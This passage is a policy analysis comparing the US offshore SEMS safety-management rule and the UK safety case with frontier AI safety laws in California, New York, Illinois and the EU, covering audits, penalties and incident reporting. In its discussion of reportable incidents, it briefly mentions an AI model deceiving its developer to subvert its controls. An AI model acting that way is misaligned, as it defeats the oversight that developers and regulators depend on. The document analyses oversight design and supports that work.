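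Large spills are just as erratic from year to year. Operators had five spills of more than 50 barrels in 2010, ten in 2015 and none in 2024. In 2017 a single spill released about 16,000 barrels, more than all the other recorded spills from 2011 to 2024 combined. Operators reported no loss of well control that year.

COS collects its own indicators from its members. These indicators worsened for several years and improved in 2021, but the National Academies thought ordinary injuries explained both changes.

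### Why the rule's own effect is hard to isolate

BSEE says on its history page that there has been "a general reduction" in injury and incident rates since 2010. That is fair for injuries, but SEMS may not have caused the reduction, because much else changed at the same time.

Any of several other changes could have reduced accidents or their consequences. The regulator raised its average number of inspectors from 77 in 2010 to 135 in 2013. In 2016 it tightened the requirements for well design and for blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency. API adopted or updated more than 250 safety standards, and the industry set up two organizations to cap runaway deepwater wells.

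Hours spent on drilling and related work also fell, from 58 million in 2012 to about 22 million in 2024. Companies removed more than 1,800 old shallow-water platforms in about a decade for economic reasons, which reduced the risk of injuries and small spills. Reporting changed as well. Some operators counted DART cases twice until BSEE clarified its form in 2018 and 2019, so part of the fall in total recordable injuries, from 1.25 per 200,000 hours in 2010 to 0.47 in 2025, comes from more consistent reporting.

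There is too little data to tell whether the rule has made disasters less likely. If a blowout on the scale of Macondo happened once every forty years on average, the chance of fifteen years without one would be e^(−15/40), or about 69 percent, even with no improvement in safety. The absence of such a blowout from 2011 to 2025 is therefore very weak evidence that the rule helps prevent the kind of accident that prompted it.

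A better test would be whether accident rates fell further among operators that had no program before the mandate than among those that already had one. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the operators without programs were mainly small companies. It would also require accident data for each operator, but BSEE keeps its safety profiles of individual operators and facilities internal.

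### Paper compliance or a higher floor

With such limited data, two committees of the National Academies relied heavily on expert judgement. The first reported in 2012, before there were many audits to examine. Its *Conclusions and Recommended Approach* called a program with all the required elements "necessary but not sufficient" for a culture of safety, and urged BSEE to judge attitudes and actions more than documentation. The committee wanted inspectors to fly out with the crew and stay on a facility long enough to see several activities. California's offshore inspectors had told it that conversations on such trips helped them learn what was really going on.

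In its 2023 report, the second committee called compulsory SEMS "potentially the most significant safety reform" to follow the disaster. It found real but uneven improvement. Its members rated the industry's implementation of SEMS and related practices between "concerning" and "neutral", with individual companies ranging from "negative" to "good". They attributed some of the progress to requiring every company to adopt SEMS, which only some had done voluntarily. But they concluded that the industry's data were not mature enough to estimate the risk of a catastrophic failure, so these ratings are informed opinion rather than measurements.

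Critics say the rule rewards paperwork. The Chemical Safety Board warned that operators could focus on completing required activities rather than on reducing risk. The drilling contractors' association made a similar complaint while SEMS II was still a proposal. BSEE has since conceded much of this, writing that the requirements "focus on documentation" and do too little to join the elements into one approach to risk. This is partly why it wants to incorporate the fourth edition of RP 75 into the regulations.

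The rule's defenders can point to the operators that had no program before. Only 54 percent of operators reported having one under the voluntary scheme, whereas auditors covered 96 percent of companies in the first audit cycle and all of them in the next three. In the fourth cycle, BSEE found that operators had set up all seventeen elements and were largely following their own practices.

So the mandate very probably raised the minimum standard of safety management. But it made the most difference to small operators, many of them working old, low-pressure wells in shallow water, where workers can be hurt but a spill of national significance is unlikely. The wells that could cause another disaster like Macondo belong mostly to deepwater operators, and the large companies among them already had safety management programs. At those companies, the rule can improve safety only if the programs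 are implemented better, and BSEE says progress on implementation has stalled.

### The British alternative

The National Commission had recommended something closer to the safety case, which the United Kingdom requires offshore. In a safety case, the duty holder must argue in detail that it has identified the major hazards of a particular installation and controls them well enough. It must then follow the safety case it has written.

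| Question | US SEMS program | UK safety case |
|---|---|---|
| What must the company show? | That it has and follows a program with seventeen elements | That it has reduced the major risks at a specific site "as low as reasonably practicable" |
| Who examines it? | Auditors whom the operator hires, and BSEE | The Health and Safety Executive |
| May work start before the regulator accepts it? | Yes, although drilling needs a separate permit | No |
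| How long is a typical inspection? | Hours or a single day, mostly on equipment | Several days, with specialists in several fields |

"As low as reasonably practicable" means that a company must keep reducing risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The British regulator usually asks whether the company follows recognized good practice, and expects a numerical analysis only where none exists. Reviewing a safety case can take twelve or more specialists several months. The regulator then "accepts" the case but does not "approve" it, so that responsibility stays with the company.

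The two systems are more alike than this suggests. The National Academies' *Incentives of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry Regulatory Structure* (2023) classifies both as management-based regulation. American regulators also review drilling plans closely before they issue permits. Since 2016, a general rule has required engineering practices that reduce risk to "the lowest level practicable", but BSEE has not indicated whether or how it would apply that rule to SEMS.

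There is some evidence, though not strong, that the British approach works better. The National Commission reported that from 2004 to 2009 the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American than in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. However, this comparison predates the SEMS rule, includes European countries besides the United Kingdom, and counts deaths of all kinds, so it cannot show that safety cases prevent more blowouts than SEMS does.

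The other evidence comes from the United States, where since 1995 the regulator has required companies to submit a plan for each deepwater production system, with an analysis of its risks, and to wait for approval. By 2013 it had approved 1,271 plans for 410 projects, which produced 6 billion barrels of oil with one death and no significant spills, according to the National Academies. The 2023 committee considered this process a notable success and close to a safety case. But the process covers only production systems, which is presumably why Macondo, an exploration well, is not counted in this record. There is also no comparison with similar projects that went ahead without such a plan.

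Adopting safety cases throughout would require a different kind of regulator. BSEE has little expertise outside well design and production engineering. It tends to enforce specific rules, while its British counterpart negotiates with companies over good practice. Britain can also update what counts as good practice by administrative decision, while BSEE generally has to go through rulemaking.

A safety case is attractive mainly because someone outside the company examines the company's reasoning before work begins. Under SEMS, a deficient program may go unnoticed until an audit up to three years later, or until a major failure. Still, a regulator's prior acceptance might not have prevented the Deepwater Horizon disaster. BP's team was changing its procedures in the last days before the blowout, long after a regulator would have accepted the safety case.

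## The rule as a model for AI safety legislation

A frontier safety framework is the AI industry's counterpart to a SEMS program. It sets out how a developer will test its most capable models for severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and what the developer will do if it finds them. Anthropic published an early one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Three American states and the European Union have since required such frameworks by law.

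### From company policy to legal duty

California's SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025, was the first of the state laws. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments.

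California's legislature reasoned much as BOEMRE had in 2010. It found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some did not report consistently or fully enough.

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the state's earlier text with California's ten topics and created an office in the Department of Financial Services with power to write further rules. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026).

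| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

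All three laws aim at catastrophic risk, which they define as a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The Deepwater Horizon explosion killed or seriously injured 28 people, so it would not have met the casualty threshold.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of all these texts, the code is the most like RP 75 because it is one document for a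 whole industry, although independent experts drafted it rather than a trade association.

### The offshore rule in the AI debate

Searches found no author who cites SEMS or RP 75 in arguing about AI, so the comparison has to start from the two sets of rules. The nearest thing to a survey of precedents is *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), which scored federal agencies on five measures, including staff expertise, fines against large companies and the use of risk assessments. The Environmental Protection Agency scored highest, and the offshore safety regulator is not among the high scorers the paper lists. An offshore regulator might have done better on a sixth measure, attention to rare and very severe accidents, which the paper dropped for lack of valid results.

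Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned case studies of standards in other industries, asked whether there is much precedent for voluntary standards shaping later regulation. RP 75 is a clear precedent, since the voluntary text became the core of the regulation. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes self-regulation as likely to be insufficient for the most capable models but useful for building what formal regulation would need. RP 75 was similarly insufficient on its own but useful to offshore regulators.

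The second argument concerns the order in which principles and rules are introduced. Jonas Schuett and co-authors proposed in 2024 that governments first require AI developers to follow broad principles, supervise closely how they do it, and add specific rules as knowledge improves. Offshore regulation developed in the opposite order. Detailed equipment rules came first and stayed in force when the SEMS rule added general management duties. An operator with a poor SEMS program still needs a drilling permit and a blowout preventer that meets the regulations. The state AI laws have no comparable rules, so if a developer's framework is weak, nothing else in them requires a particular safeguard. They set broad principles, as Schuett and his co-authors proposed, but so far provide little of the close supervision.

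### Part by part

| Part | SEMS rule | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | API wrote one text; each operator builds its program on it | Each developer writes its own |
| Minimum content | Seventeen elements, some with detailed steps | Ten topics, with no set methods or risk limits |
| Must the firm follow its plan? | Yes | Yes |
| Who can read the plan? | The regulator, on request | Anyone, apart from redactions |
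| Who audits? | An outside firm, every three years | In Illinois, a third party every year from 2028 |
| Who accredits the auditor? | The Center for Offshore Safety (COS), with the regulator's approval | Nobody |
| Incidents | Operators investigate accidents and near misses; other offshore rules cover reporting | Developers report critical incidents to the state |
| Power to stop operations | The regulator can shut a facility; any worker can halt a dangerous task | No power to halt a dangerous model |
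| How does the text change? | The regulator adopts a new edition by rulemaking | The developer revises its framework |

The first and last rows matter most. An AI developer changes its own legal duties when it revises its framework, whereas offshore operators' duties stayed the same when API issued a new edition of RP 75 in 2019. Suppose a framework commits a company to hold back any model with a certain dangerous ability until the company's security reaches a stated level. If the security work falls behind, the company could lower that level and release the model. It would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and it could not lie about either. But the laws set no test for a good justification, so the main deterrent is embarrassment. The offshore rule's management of change requirement at least makes operators review a change before making it.

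The laws give officials little power to intervene in the meantime. New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement. The statement covers owners, addresses and contact people, not safety, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A $1 million fine for a developer that breaks its own framework is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be covered. The EU's AI Act goes further and lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model.

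The state AI laws also give workers less power than the offshore rule, under which even a caterer can stop a job that looks deadly. California and Illinois protect employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. If someone stole a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the developer would not have to report the theft as unauthorised access unless it led to death or injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls, even if no one has been hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, the laws mostly require developers to report accidents, whereas the SEMS rule also requires operators to learn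 from near misses.

### Illinois's audits and SEMS II

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, though the other two considered them. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version of SB 53 that required yearly audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law doesn't require any. New York's original bill also required audits, but legislators removed the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

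The audits in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are in some respects stricter than those of SEMS II. They take place every year instead of every three years. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

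The Illinois act is weaker than the offshore rule on what happens after an audit. The offshore regulator can reject an operator's plan for correcting deficiencies. Illinois requires the auditor to make recommendations where it finds material deviations, but does not require the developer to adopt them. The developer may also redact the copy of the audit report it gives the state. The act does not let the state order another audit or conduct one itself, as the offshore regulator can.

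Illinois doesn't have an accrediting body either. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted auditing standards, but there is little agreement yet on what a competent audit of frontier AI safety involves. Unless somebody settles a common method before 2028, Illinois will probably get audits as inconsistent as the first SEMS ones. If the state leaves that work to the industry, it may end up with an industry body like COS.

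Even a good audit would have the same limit as an offshore audit. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the law and with its own framework, but they do not have to decide whether the framework itself is any good.

### What the offshore record supports

The best argument for starting with a voluntary standard is that lawmakers can use it quickly, as the offshore regulator did after the blowout. Illinois legislators moved even faster. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that a senator filed the first amendment on May 11, the Senate passed the bill 52–5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110–0 on May 27. Their ready-made text was mostly California's statute, whose ten topics they copied almost word for word.

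The states also did this without a disaster to prompt them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many industries got rigorous outside oversight only after people died. American drug approval, for example, became mandatory after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception, because industry leaders backed the 1926 federal law, believing that airplanes would not succeed commercially without safety standards.

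The drawback of acting quickly was that RP 75 became compulsory before investigators had explained the blowout, and it was weak on preventing that kind of accident. A legislature that mandated existing frameworks after an AI disaster would risk the same mistake, since those frameworks would have failed to prevent the disaster.

The other argument for a mandate is that it reaches companies that would never volunteer. Offshore, this was the rule's clearest achievement, but most of the companies it reached were small. The AI laws don't require small companies to have a framework. A developer with revenue below $500 million that trains a frontier model must only publish basic information about it and report critical incidents. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and that it might then have to legislate again. For now, the benefit of the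 laws is that they hold large developers to promises that most of them had already made. This is useful because a company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive, but the offshore evidence supports a different benefit, which is reaching companies that had made no such promise.

### What it warns against

RP 75 helped the oil industry put off a mandate for nineteen years, whereas SB 53 came two years after Anthropic's first framework. The danger of delay is now at the federal level. Levi and colleagues note the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A federal statute that relied only on voluntary frameworks could therefore undo much of what the states have done. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal regime in place of its own only if that regime includes equivalent audits,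 but that condition would not protect the Illinois act from preemption.

Industry control of the text is a larger problem for AI than it was offshore. API needed wording that many companies could accept, but an AI developer can write its framework without anyone else's agreement. The result can be much stricter or much looser than a consensus would produce, depending on how careful the developer is. The AI laws require developers to describe how they use national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, so a common text could gain influence later. The offshore experience suggests that whoever writes that text should not also lobby for the companies or accredit their auditors.

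The risk that a fixed edition will become outdated is mostly an offshore problem, because AI developers can change their frameworks as fast as they like. But the threshold of 10^26 operations can become outdated, because developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but changing them takes a new law.

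### How far the analogy holds

Offshore hazards were well understood by 2010. Engineers knew what a blowout was and what a pressure test should show, and companies had used RP 75 for seventeen years. AI risk assessment is much younger. *AI Model Registries* (2024) argued that mandatory standards work well in mature industries, where people understand how to reduce the risks, and that AI safety evaluations and incident reporting were not yet that mature.

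This is a good argument against fixing one detailed text in law, as the SEMS rule did. It is a weaker argument against requiring each developer to write a plan and follow it, as governments tend to do when they don't know the right measures themselves. But that lack of knowledge does limit what an auditor can find out. After Macondo, experts could say that the crew had misread the pressure test. When an AI model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, it may lack them, or the testers may have failed to bring them out. An auditor who confirms that the company ran the test as planned still doesn't know which.

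An AI developer can also release several models between yearly audits, whereas an offshore platform may stand for decades. The state laws partly address this by requiring a report with each new model. The report is the closest thing in those laws to a British safety case, because it covers a particular system and must appear by the time of release. But it only has to summarise the developer's assessments, and no official has to accept it first.

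The small number of companies makes the laws hard to evaluate. Even offshore, where there are far more companies to study, nobody has isolated the effect of SEMS on accidents. The states will publish incident data only in anonymised totals, which will make it harder to compare developers. But the states can supervise a handful of companies closely if they have the staff. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, which gives both states a way to pay for specialists. New York's new office can also require more information by regulation.
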